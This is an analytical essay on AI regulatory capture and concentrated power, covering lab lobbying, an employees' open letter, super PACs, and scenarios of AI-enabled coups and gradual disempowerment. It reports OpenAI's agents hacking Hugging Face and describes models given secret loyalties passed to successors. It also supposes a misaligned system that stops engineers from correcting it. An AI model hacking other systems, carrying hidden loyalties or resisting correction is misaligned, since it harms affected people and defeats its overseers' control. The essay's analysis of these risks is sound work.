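A company may also support a rule because the rule costs its rivals more than it costs the company. Suppose a law requires outside testing before every major release. A lab that already pays for such tests might spend an extra $5 million a year on paperwork, while a rival starting from nothing spends $50 million. The first lab loses money under the law but gains an advantage over its rival. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. So a company's willingness to accept a burden doesn't prove that it is acting against its own interests.

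Influence through expertise is harder to avoid. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise ask experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies. Those companies can therefore shape the rules without anyone being corrupt. For example, if only a lab's engineers can say how long a safety test takes, officials will probably set the deadline the engineers suggest.

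Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They asked which outcomes would count as capture and how companies try to bring them about. The experts most often named these channels:

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems and policies officials discuss | 15 |
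| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious firms | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that puts too much weight on some goals. Their main concerns did not include a strict law that shuts out small competitors, which many of Anthropic's opponents fear. The counts measure how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies succeeded with it.

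Evidence that companies succeed in influencing rules is easier to find outside AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of how public comments bring evidence to regulators, cites a 2006 study by Jason and Susan Webb Yackee that compared about 30 American rules with nearly 1,700 comments on the drafts. They found that agencies changed the final rules to suit businesses but not other commenters. Businesses may have sent better evidence, but even then, groups that could afford less research had less influence.

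Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies use their own safety work to steer regulators towards voluntary standards. A lab that publishes impressive test results can tell lawmakers that it has the problem under control. The argument holds even if the tests are good, because it is about how safety work is used, but it doesn't show that lawmakers would otherwise have passed stricter rules.

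### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

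They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers this distinction essential because people who doubt that a slowdown is needed now could still sign. The number of signatories later reached 1,324, according to Simon Willison's weblog. On the day of publication, the AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures with each company's employee count on LinkedIn. By his figures, which Mowshowitz quotes, 546 people at Anthropic had signed (9.8% of its staff), compared with 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google DeepMind (1.9%).

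We can't infer from these shares what the other employees think, since many may never have seen the letter. But the signatories were unusually senior. They included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Almost nobody from Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, seems to have signed.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, though OpenAI was more guarded. It said that the world may at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said pacing was "in everyone's interest".

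A year earlier, Altman had opposed a patchwork of state AI laws because it would slow OpenAI down, which he didn't think was "in anyone's interest", as quoted in The Week's *Why do GOP lawmakers want to ban state-level AI regulation?* He may have changed his mind as the models became more dangerous. But someone could also hold both positions at once, opposing limits that state legislatures write while supporting limits that OpenAI helps design.

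### Rule-making or restraint?

In *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Truthout, 2026), Tim Scott argues for treating the letter with suspicion, though he accepts that many signatories are sincere and that coordinated restraint may be necessary. He objects that the letter doesn't specify who decides when development must slow, what would trigger the decision or who oversees the companies. Governments depend on the companies for information and expertise, so the companies that create the danger could end up helping to define it. Scott also points out that testing and monitoring AI takes human labour, often badly paid, and that the signatories asked for no protections for those workers.

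The letter's text confirms Scott's complaint about workers, but the warning about capture is a forecast. The letter proposes no terms, let alone any that favour the largest labs, so capture would have to happen later, when officials write the rules. Scott's questions are best read as a list of what to check at that point.

Some AI safety critics dislike the vagueness for the opposite reason. Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, complained that the letter plays down the danger. He compared it to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge's chance of collapsing is small or very large, but announce that the bridge could make commuting much better. He rejected the words "To realize AI's potential" because they present AI as a good thing that needs only a little extra care. He preferred the call to address "emerging risks" but found it ambiguous, since a reader might take it to mean hacking and a signatory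 the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous, but thinks a blunter letter would have attracted fewer important people.

The companies' main defence is that none of them can slow down alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In a simple example with two labs, the first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for Lab A, and the second is how good it is for Lab B.

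| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B slows down, Lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is therefore better for Lab A whatever Lab B does. The same is true for Lab B, so both race and get 1 each, when they would get 3 each if both slowed down. With a penalty of 2 for racing, Lab A would get 2 by racing if Lab B slowed down and −1 if Lab B raced, so slowing down would be better in both cases.

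This is a good reason to want a rule, and it explains why an honest company might ask for one while continuing to race. But the same numbers could describe two companies that want to fix prices. Each would make more money if both charged more, but each is tempted to undercut the other. The dilemma explains why companies would want help keeping an agreement, but it can't show whether the agreement benefits everyone else.

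Agreements between competitors to hold back products are suspect under American antitrust law, and a safety motive may not excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. Geoff Penington, who signed the letter at OpenAI, acknowledged that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks without waiting for new leadership in Washington. Their suspicion is reasonable for a private deal, since an exemption would remove one of the few outside checks on what the companies agree to. It applies less to a public law requiring every lab to slow down, because Congress would write the law and courts could review how officials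 apply it.

People outside the industry also want the labs to coordinate. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI said coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. These lawmakers have little obvious reason to protect OpenAI's market share, though like other officials they depend partly on the labs for information about the danger.

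The companies may also have had a more ordinary motive, which was to make regulation predictable. In the two months before the letter, the Trump administration had begun restricting frontier models with few published rules. Fortune reported that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company whose models officials can halt at short notice may prefer a formal system, even a strict one, because it can plan around the rules.

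### Which terms would favour the largest companies

Rules can protect existing companies through details that look technical. Fixed costs are the simplest example. A $5 million audit costs 0.05% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, but 25% for a start-up with $20 million.

Lawmakers usually deal with this through thresholds. California's frontier AI law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its most expensive requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. But thresholds go out of date. A developer that now trains with a tenth of the limit and quadruples its computing power every year would cross the computing threshold in less than two years.

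| Term | Version that favours the largest labs | Version that burdens them |
|---|---|---|
| Audit costs | Every developer pays the same | Only large developers must pay |
| Computing threshold | A ban on training anything bigger than the leaders' current models | Extra duties above a high limit |
| Existing models | Only new models need approval | Models already on sale need it too |
| Licences | Officials issue a small fixed number | Anyone who passes the test gets one |

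Exempting existing models could matter most in a slowdown. If officials required approval for every new model above today's level, the labs already at that level could keep selling their existing models while a newcomer waited. Even without an exemption, a slowdown could protect the leaders by giving them longer to earn money from their advantage, or it could help competitors catch up. The outcome depends on whether the rule restricts only the most advanced models or everyone's.

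Anthropic gets most of the accusations. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, accused the company in 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. In 2026 he said that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* contends that Amodei's fears conveniently crush his competition. These critics can point to Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and the policy frameworks Anthropic released with it, which together call for binding audits of frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

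Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. He pointed out, Fortune reported in August, that many of the rules it has supported exempt developers below a certain revenue or training cost, or apply only to the most capable models. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but it doesn't address the charge that a rule could hurt Anthropic's large rivals more than Anthropic, which already works with outside evaluators.

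Amodei has the clearest commercial interest in another of his proposals, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of another company's model. Distillation lets competitors, including Chinese ones, cheaply copy some of an expensive model's abilities. Stopping it might well improve security, but it would also directly protect Anthropic's revenue.

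Dean Ball made a more general objection in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), arguing that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. He worried more that a central AI regulator would face pressure from teachers, doctors, lawyers and others whose work AI threatens. Ball has since joined OpenAI and signed "Pacing the Frontier". The history he cites suggests that capture by the frontier labs is somewhat less likely, but for most of that period technology companies were making software that small competitors could also afford to build. Frontier AI costs far more to build, so its makers have more to gain from keeping others out.

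### The White House commitment

Two months after the letter, the companies got an agreement with no penalties at all. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan:

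- **Audits.** The companies accept outside evaluation, with only broad requirements for what it should cover.
- **Reporting.** An independent committee of each company's board reviews internal progress reports on its controls. Duball mentions no duty to publish these reports or send them to the government.
- **Controls.** The companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems.
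- **Sanctions.** Nobody announced a way to enforce any of this.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In the two-lab example, these terms would set the penalty for racing close to zero. A company that broke the commitment might lose some public trust, but it would keep any lead it gained.

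Trump defended self-policing by saying AI models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to get into them. This is a clear example of capture through expertise, because the government can't easily check the companies and so leaves the checking to them. The companies' knowledge would be as much a reason to hire more government evaluators as to do without them.

The companies' own staff can check the models, but executives can overrule them. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about security months before its agents hacked Hugging Face. An outside evaluator with no power to delay a release would be in much the same position as those employees, though it might be free to speak publicly.

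The commitment doesn't appear to shield the companies from lawsuits, despite Gebru's charge that they were lobbying to avoid liability. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action under existing law over the Hugging Face hack, and that a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped file it. The Federal Trade Commission can also treat a company's broken public promises as deception, although Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with AI problems.

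Whether the commitment counts as capture depends on what would have happened without it. Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked, so the immediate alternative was probably no agreement. Even weak audits are slightly better than that. The danger is that politicians will treat the commitment as a substitute for a law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start, which will look fair if the companies now support binding versions of the same audits.

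### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors also spend money to try to influence who writes the rules. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a campaign group that can spend unlimited sums in American elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. It wants a single national framework in place of state AI laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored a law on frontier AI safety and was running for Congress.

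Anthropic took the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future began with at least five times as much. Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections.

Super PACs can influence politicians they spend nothing on. In 2024 a cryptocurrency group, Fairshake, spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, who lost his seat. Its advertisements mostly didn't mention cryptocurrency, but other members of Congress could still see that opposing the industry might endanger their own seats. Leading the Future follows a similar strategy, so its success depends partly on bills that legislators are too frightened to introduce, which are hard to count.

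The November 2026 elections went badly for that strategy. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups that favour AI safety did well. It also judged that the issue of AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Transformer isn't a neutral source on who won, because it depends mainly on funding from Coefficient Giving, which shares many of the safety groups' aims.

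A group's winning record is also poor evidence of its influence. Campaign groups like to support candidates who are going to win anyway, and in a Democratic landslide a group that backs more Democrats will look effective. Estimating the money's effect would require comparing candidates of the same party in similar districts, with and without AI money. The result does show that spending more than $100 million didn't guarantee the industry a friendly Congress.

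### Why the critics look in opposite places

AI safety critics mostly see capture in campaigns *against* regulation. They think the labs are building something that could kill everyone, so they consider almost any enforceable limit on the labs better than none. They see Leading the Future as the obvious example of an industry spending money to prevent regulation. When Anthropic asks for audits, they tend to worry that the audits will be too weak.

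AI ethics critics more often see capture in campaigns *for* regulation, because they doubt that the companies are asking for the right rules. A law about runaway AI does not help a job applicant whom a hiring program wrongly rejects. It may even make things worse if it gives the companies a reputation for responsibility and a permanent role as advisers. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that criticises the power of technology companies, describes a broader pattern in which these companies bend laws in their favour, co-opt political processes and tie their future to the government's plans for national dominance. On that view, the companies ask for some rules and fight others as part of the same strategy.

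The two views overlap more than the public quarrel suggests. After the White House meeting, Gebru complained that companies were escaping rules, and safety critics make the same complaint. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about both weak regulation and regulation with lopsided goals. The groups disagree mainly about which missing rule matters most, so each notices the lobbying against the rules it wants.

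The record differs a good deal between companies:

| Company | Support for limits | Opposition to limits, or commercial interest | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman's calls for regulation in 2023; endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" | Lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act; opposed California's 2024 bill; its president funds Leading the Future | A strong case that it has tried to weaken specific rules while supporting regulation in general |
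| Anthropic | Endorsed California's 2025 law; opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws; gave $20 million to Public First Action | Asked California to soften the 2024 bill; would profit from a crackdown on distillation | Real support for some binding rules, several of which also suit its business |
| Meta | Senior staff signed the letter | Opposed the 2024 bill; funds its own super PACs | A campaign against regulation |
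| Google | Some DeepMind staff signed the letter | Opposed the 2024 bill | Resistance to at least one major bill, with less visible campaigning |
| xAI | Musk supported the 2024 bill | Almost no staff signed the letter | Too mixed to support either charge |

Anthropic's record is the hardest to judge. It asked California to drop some of the 2024 bill's provisions for enforcement before any harm had occurred, and after lawmakers amended the bill, it said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. People who suspect capture can accurately say that Anthropic sought to remove the parts it disliked, and its defenders can accurately say that it supported the bill more than its main competitors did.

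No American law has yet given the frontier labs the kind of protection the Civil Aeronautics Board gave the airlines. California's law puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, and there is no federal law on frontier AI to capture. So far the evidence for capture is much stronger where companies have weakened or prevented rules than where they have asked for them. That could change once Congress starts writing a law on pacing, because the labs would then negotiate over thresholds and exemptions worth billions of dollars.

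## Control by a few people as a danger separate from misalignment

Even a law that no company had captured could leave a few people in control of the most capable AI systems. Power concentration means that control over AI, and through it over the economy or the state, passes to a few people or organisations. AI ethics critics think this is already happening. Many people who worry about superintelligence fear a similar outcome if researchers succeed in making it obey.

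### Market power, political influence and seizure

A company has market power if it can raise prices or dictate terms without losing many customers, because they have no better alternative. It has political influence if it can change decisions that other people formally make, as OpenAI tried to do when it lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. Someone seizes power by taking over decisions that legally belong to others, who can't take them back. A general who arrests the parliament does this, and so does an elected president who cancels the next election and stays in office.

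A customer who pays too much for computing power can complain to a competition authority, and voters can replace a senator who listens only to donors. But after someone seizes power, the courts and elections that would normally correct an abuse no longer work. Market power and political influence can help someone seize power, but most monopolists never tried to overthrow a government, and most dictators took power without ever owning a large company.

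Power today is far less concentrated than in the extreme case. *Extreme power concentration*, by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization with roots in effective altruism, reports that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns as much as 1%, and more than two billion people live in electoral democracies. But almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, so in much of the world a small group already holds most of the political power.

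Some cases are hard to classify. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, described a scenario in which America keeps holding elections and the candidate who offers the most generous benefits wins. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else reads and believes, but people don't mind because they are getting rich. If voters could no longer reverse a decision that the oligarchs cared about, the oligarchs would effectively have seized power, even though elections continued.

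### An obedient system and a democratic one

Two thought experiments show how power concentration differs from misalignment. In the first, a single firm owns a superintelligence that has no hidden goals and does exactly what the firm's five directors intend. The directors tell it to bankrupt their competitors, then to find something embarrassing about every politician who might object, then to design weapons that no army can match. Everyone else loses control of the future, although the system is not misaligned. Better alignment research wouldn't have helped them, because the directors' plan depended on the system's obedience.

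In the second scenario, an international public body builds the superintelligence. Elected representatives choose its goals after long public debate, anyone can read the accounts, and no company makes a profit. But the engineers make a mistake in training, and the system pursues a goal nobody voted for. By the time they notice, it can stop them from correcting it. The voters lose control too, because the system doesn't follow the instructions they have the right to give.

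| | A few people give the instructions | Elected representatives give the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **The system obeys** | Its owners can impose their wishes on everyone else | The public keeps control, though a majority could still oppress a minority |
| **The system is misaligned** | The owners lose control along with everyone else | The public loses control despite a fair process |

The two dangers are therefore logically separate, but control by a few people can make harm from misalignment more likely. Outside scientists would have a better chance of spotting the engineers' mistake in a public project with open records than in a secretive firm. Someone who uses AI to seize power also has to trust it with an enormous task while few people are left to check its work, which would give a misaligned system its best opportunity to cause harm.

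Some people think the distinction between control by a few people and misalignment isn't worth much. The forum post *New 80k problem profile* records two of their objections. The first is that most takeovers would involve both people and AI systems seeking power, so nobody could tell at the time which kind was happening. The second is that the distinction hardly matters, because humanity would lose most of the value of its future either way.

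The distinction is still useful in mixed cases because the two dangers require different precautions. Engineers can test a model for goals it shouldn't have, but a model that passes every test could still belong to someone who plans to ignore the next election. Whether the outcomes are equally bad depends partly on the ruler. A human dictator would probably want at least some people to exist and flourish, but a misaligned system might not.

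### AI Now's case against concentrated private power

AI ethics critics' case against control by a few companies doesn't depend on superintelligence. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, told ministers and company executives at Britain's AI Safety Summit that a handful of companies were entrenching their dominance over the economy and social institutions. In Kak's account, these companies grew rich by collecting data about their users while regulators acted too late, and they spent that wealth on computing power and talent. Now the belief that larger models are always better increases demand for chips, cloud computing and high-quality data, which few companies other than Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Microsoft can supply.

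Kak also warned of "single points of failure". If most banks rely on the same model to judge risk, for example, they may all make the same mistake at the same time. This danger comes from market power alone, so it would exist even if the supplier had no interest in politics and its model worked well nearly all the time.

Anthropic's rapid rise is some evidence against the idea that the market is closed to new competitors. But Anthropic relied on money from Amazon and Google, two of the companies Kak named, so its success hasn't made those companies less important.

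AI Now developed the argument in its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*. *Artificial Power* argues that companies and governments often use AI *on* people, such as workers and patients, who had no say in its use. It also argues that promises about artificial general intelligence help companies justify their growing power. Kak and her colleagues therefore care less about whether a system follows instructions than about who gives them and who is affected by the results.

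Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led the White House science office, asked AI safety researchers in *Science* in July 2023 on whose terms safety would be defined. They argued that no group of experts, and especially not technologists alone, should decide which risks count and which values AI systems should follow. Their question applies directly to the obedient superintelligence, which is perfectly safe on the directors' terms.

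At the summit, Kak similarly asked "safety for whom?" and quoted Vice President Kamala Harris, who had said that losing health coverage or going to prison because of a faulty algorithm is existential for the person affected. The remark is a fair reminder that averages can hide severe harm to individuals. But Harris was using "existential" in a different sense, so her remark doesn't bear on the risk of human extinction.

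Some AI ethics critics also object to arguing about superintelligence at all. In May 2024 Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf discussed the journal issue they had edited, which included the TESCREAL paper, with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Metcalf said reviewers at other venues had discouraged several contributors from naming power as a problem. Burrell refused to answer one grand vision of the future with another. Like Gebru and Torres, she would rather see engineers build tools for particular tasks, such as diagnosing a disease.

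Burrell's proposal would help more against misalignment than against power concentration. A program that only reads chest scans is unlikely to escape human control. But a government can build a police state from narrow tools, such as separate programs to recognise faces, transcribe phone calls and track cars. Each would do a single well-defined job, and engineers could test it thoroughly.

### How AI could replace the people rulers need

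Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the best-known account of how AI could help someone seize power in 2025. It starts from the fact that nobody has ever ruled alone:

1. A ruler needs soldiers, police officers, officials and technicians to carry out orders.
2. These people can refuse, leak the plan or change sides. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.
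3. AI systems may become able to do most of these jobs. Unless someone designs them to refuse illegal orders, they will obey whoever controls them.
4. The ruler will then need far fewer people.
5. A small group could therefore carry out a plan that too many people would previously have refused to support.

Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each has a 10% chance of refusing or warning someone. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI replaces 15 of them, the chance that the other five go along is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Real commanders don't decide independently, because each wants to end up on the winning side, so a coup can succeed or collapse all at once. But replacing commanders with AI still clearly makes a refusal or warning less likely, even if the AI is no cleverer than the commanders it replaces.

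Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also describe two dangers that arise earlier, during the systems' development. Someone with access to training could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it seems to serve its customers but favours one person when it matters. If that model helps to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. The head of a leading AI project might have exclusive access for some months to the equivalent of millions of expert hackers, strategists and weapons designers. Outsiders could see an army full of loyal machines, but they might not discover either danger until it was too late.

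Some governments already want to replace officials with AI. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that Russia's digital development minister said last year that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and that the United Arab Emirates plans to hand half of its federal government operations to AI agents within two years. These are ambitions, and a government could have ordinary reasons for wanting a cheaper civil service. But dictators have an extra reason. They have usually had to choose between competent subordinates, who might overthrow them, and loyal ones, who govern badly, and AI offers them competence without the risk of betrayal.

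Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier think the offer is mostly an illusion. A dictator who automates the state comes to depend on the few engineers who maintain it, and can't judge their work. The engineers decide which warnings reach the dictator, and during an uprising they could delay alerts by a few hours or make a camera network fail. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes replaced them. Officials can also resist. A Chinese system that compared more than 150 government databases flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, and local governments began to abandon it in 2019.

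In the example with the commanders, the engineers would be among the five people who are left. They could refuse, but this would protect the public less than a mass refusal would. A ruler can pay five people enormous salaries, watch them closely and make sure they would fall with the regime. The engineers might also want to run the country themselves. The objection also depends on AI continuing to need human engineers, which Gunitsky claims only for "the foreseeable future". If AI systems soon do most of the research on their successors, they might do the maintenance as well.

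Most autocracies can't build frontier models, so they would have to rent them from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the large data centre that the United Arab Emirates is building in Abu Dhabi, and the US government could cut off access to American models. This dependence would make a coup with rented AI risky for a Gulf ruler, but it shifts the power to the US government and a few American companies.

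### Losing influence without a coup

People might also lose control without anyone trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that modern societies mostly serve human interests because they can't function without human participation. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and cultures need people to make and pass on ideas. People have explicit control through voting and consumer choice, and their usefulness also gives them a good deal of bargaining power.

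Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages. It has a selfish reason to pay for schools and hospitals, because healthy, educated workers pay more tax. If AI does most of the work and the government gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies, it can cut spending on schools without losing much revenue. The AI companies now have more money to influence elections and the news, and can use it to oppose laws that would protect human jobs. Fewer people then have work, which makes the government even more dependent on the companies. Kulveit and colleagues think such pressures would reinforce one another until people could no longer reverse them.

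Even the people at the top might lose control. A chief executive who insists on checking every decision an AI system makes will be slower than a competitor who doesn't. If customers and investors prefer the faster company, executives will face pressure to stop checking. They could lose control this way even though each choice is sensible, and even if every AI system does what its user asks.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit anywhere in the table of thought experiments. AI systems could obey, many people could own them, and elected representatives could remain in office, but human wishes would still have less and less effect on what happened. So giving everyone an obedient AI system might prevent a coup but not gradual disempowerment.

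The evidence is mixed. Several oil states, whose rulers don't depend on taxing their people, give them little say in government. Oil-rich Norway, however, was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway and retired people suggest that strong institutions can preserve people's influence after their labour stops mattering to the budget. But Norway still needs its people to staff its hospitals, police and army, and pensioners can rely on younger people who would protest if the government stopped counting their votes. No country has yet run a democracy in which the state hardly needs its people.

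### How likely is control by fewer than 25 people?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

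Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. In the two largest, either an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI or the head of a democratic government allies with a leading AI company. Routes through AI company leaders add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which could notice it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

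The 23% figure is easy to misquote because it assumes that superintelligence is built and that alignment is solved. Someone might think there is a 60% chance of superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance that researchers would then solve alignment. Both happen in 30% of cases, and 23% of 30% is about 7%. Evan Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk mostly covers cases in which alignment fails, so a low figure for one estimate is no reason to lower the other.

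The 23% is also a judgement. It combines the author's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Breaking a question into parts can expose a contradiction, but the answer still depends on guesses.

A government that controls an army and the courts can stop most companies, so a chief executive acting alone is probably less dangerous than a president. But that protection disappears if the president and the company work together. AI ethics critics who watch only the companies may therefore miss part of the danger, as may AI safety critics who want to put the most capable models under a single government's control.

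### Are both groups fighting the same problem?

Some people who want the two groups of critics to cooperate think they already have a common enemy. Their argument, which can be called the shared-cause thesis, has three premises:

1. A few AI companies make decisions that affect everyone, and hardly anybody can hold them to account.
2. This unaccountable power is the root cause of both the harms AI does now and the risk of catastrophe.
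3. The same measures, such as slowing down research, deflating hype and increasing public scrutiny, would reduce both.

They conclude that AI ethics critics and AI safety critics should form one political coalition, because reckless companies would be dangerous whether AI is a stochastic parrot or close to superintelligence.

The first premise is mostly right, since OpenAI's choice of mathematics problems and Anthropic's redactions affected many people who had no say in them. But the premise leaves out governments. American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models, and heads of government account for most of Forethought's 23%.

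The second premise is too strong. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a computer model that singled out people without Dutch citizenship. An elected government did that without help from any frontier lab. A democratic public project could also build a misaligned superintelligence, so catastrophe doesn't require a powerful company either. Unaccountable power makes both kinds of harm more likely, since people who answer to nobody can take more risks with other people's lives, but it isn't necessarily the root of either.

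Concentration might reduce the danger of misalignment. Frontier labs hurry partly because they have rivals. A company with no competitors could take as long as it liked over safety tests, while breaking up the largest company might create more competitors. An AI ethics critic would see a monopoly as the worst outcome, but an AI safety critic might prefer one careful monopoly to several careless competitors. However, a monopolist might not be careful, because it would also have less to fear from dissatisfied customers.

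The third premise is true of some measures and false of others. Independent inspections could reveal both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. But allowing only a few approved organisations to train powerful models could reduce the risk of an accident while giving those organisations more power. Publishing models' trained parameters could spread power more widely but increase the risk of an accident, because more people would have access to the parameters and nobody could recall them.

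In August 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he feared both that a handful of companies or people would control AI and that AI would escape human control (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). He thinks fear of AI escaping human control could help a few companies or people gain control of it, because frightened people may "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley takes this as a dig at Dario Amodei, who wants governments to have more power over AI.

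Altman's logic is sound, and many emergency powers have outlasted the emergency. But OpenAI would also face fewer restrictions if people accepted his argument. Its most powerful models are as closed as Anthropic's, and someone worried about a few companies controlling AI could equally conclude that OpenAI should have less liberty.

The coalition could still make sense even though the second premise fails. Suppose one family objects to a chemical works because of the noise, and their neighbours object because it might explode. They can oppose a new building together without agreeing on a root cause. But the alliance will break down if the owners offer to make the works quieter, or to move all the dangerous chemicals into one well-guarded but noisy building. European campaigns against genetically modified crops held together for years even though some members worried about health and others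 about corporate control of seeds. But those campaigners mostly wanted to keep the crops out, so they shared a goal.

AI ethics critics might also fear losing the argument inside the coalition, because AI safety groups have much more money and could end up choosing the slogans. Burrell's refusal to debate grand visions suggests that she would not join on those terms. A coalition for particular laws would be easier to hold together than one that had to agree on what AI is.

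### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The hardest case for the shared-cause thesis began in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to drop both prohibitions. Anthropic refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

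The Pentagon said it couldn't rely on Claude during operations because Anthropic could change the model's safeguards and one of its executives had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the company had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". It also argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

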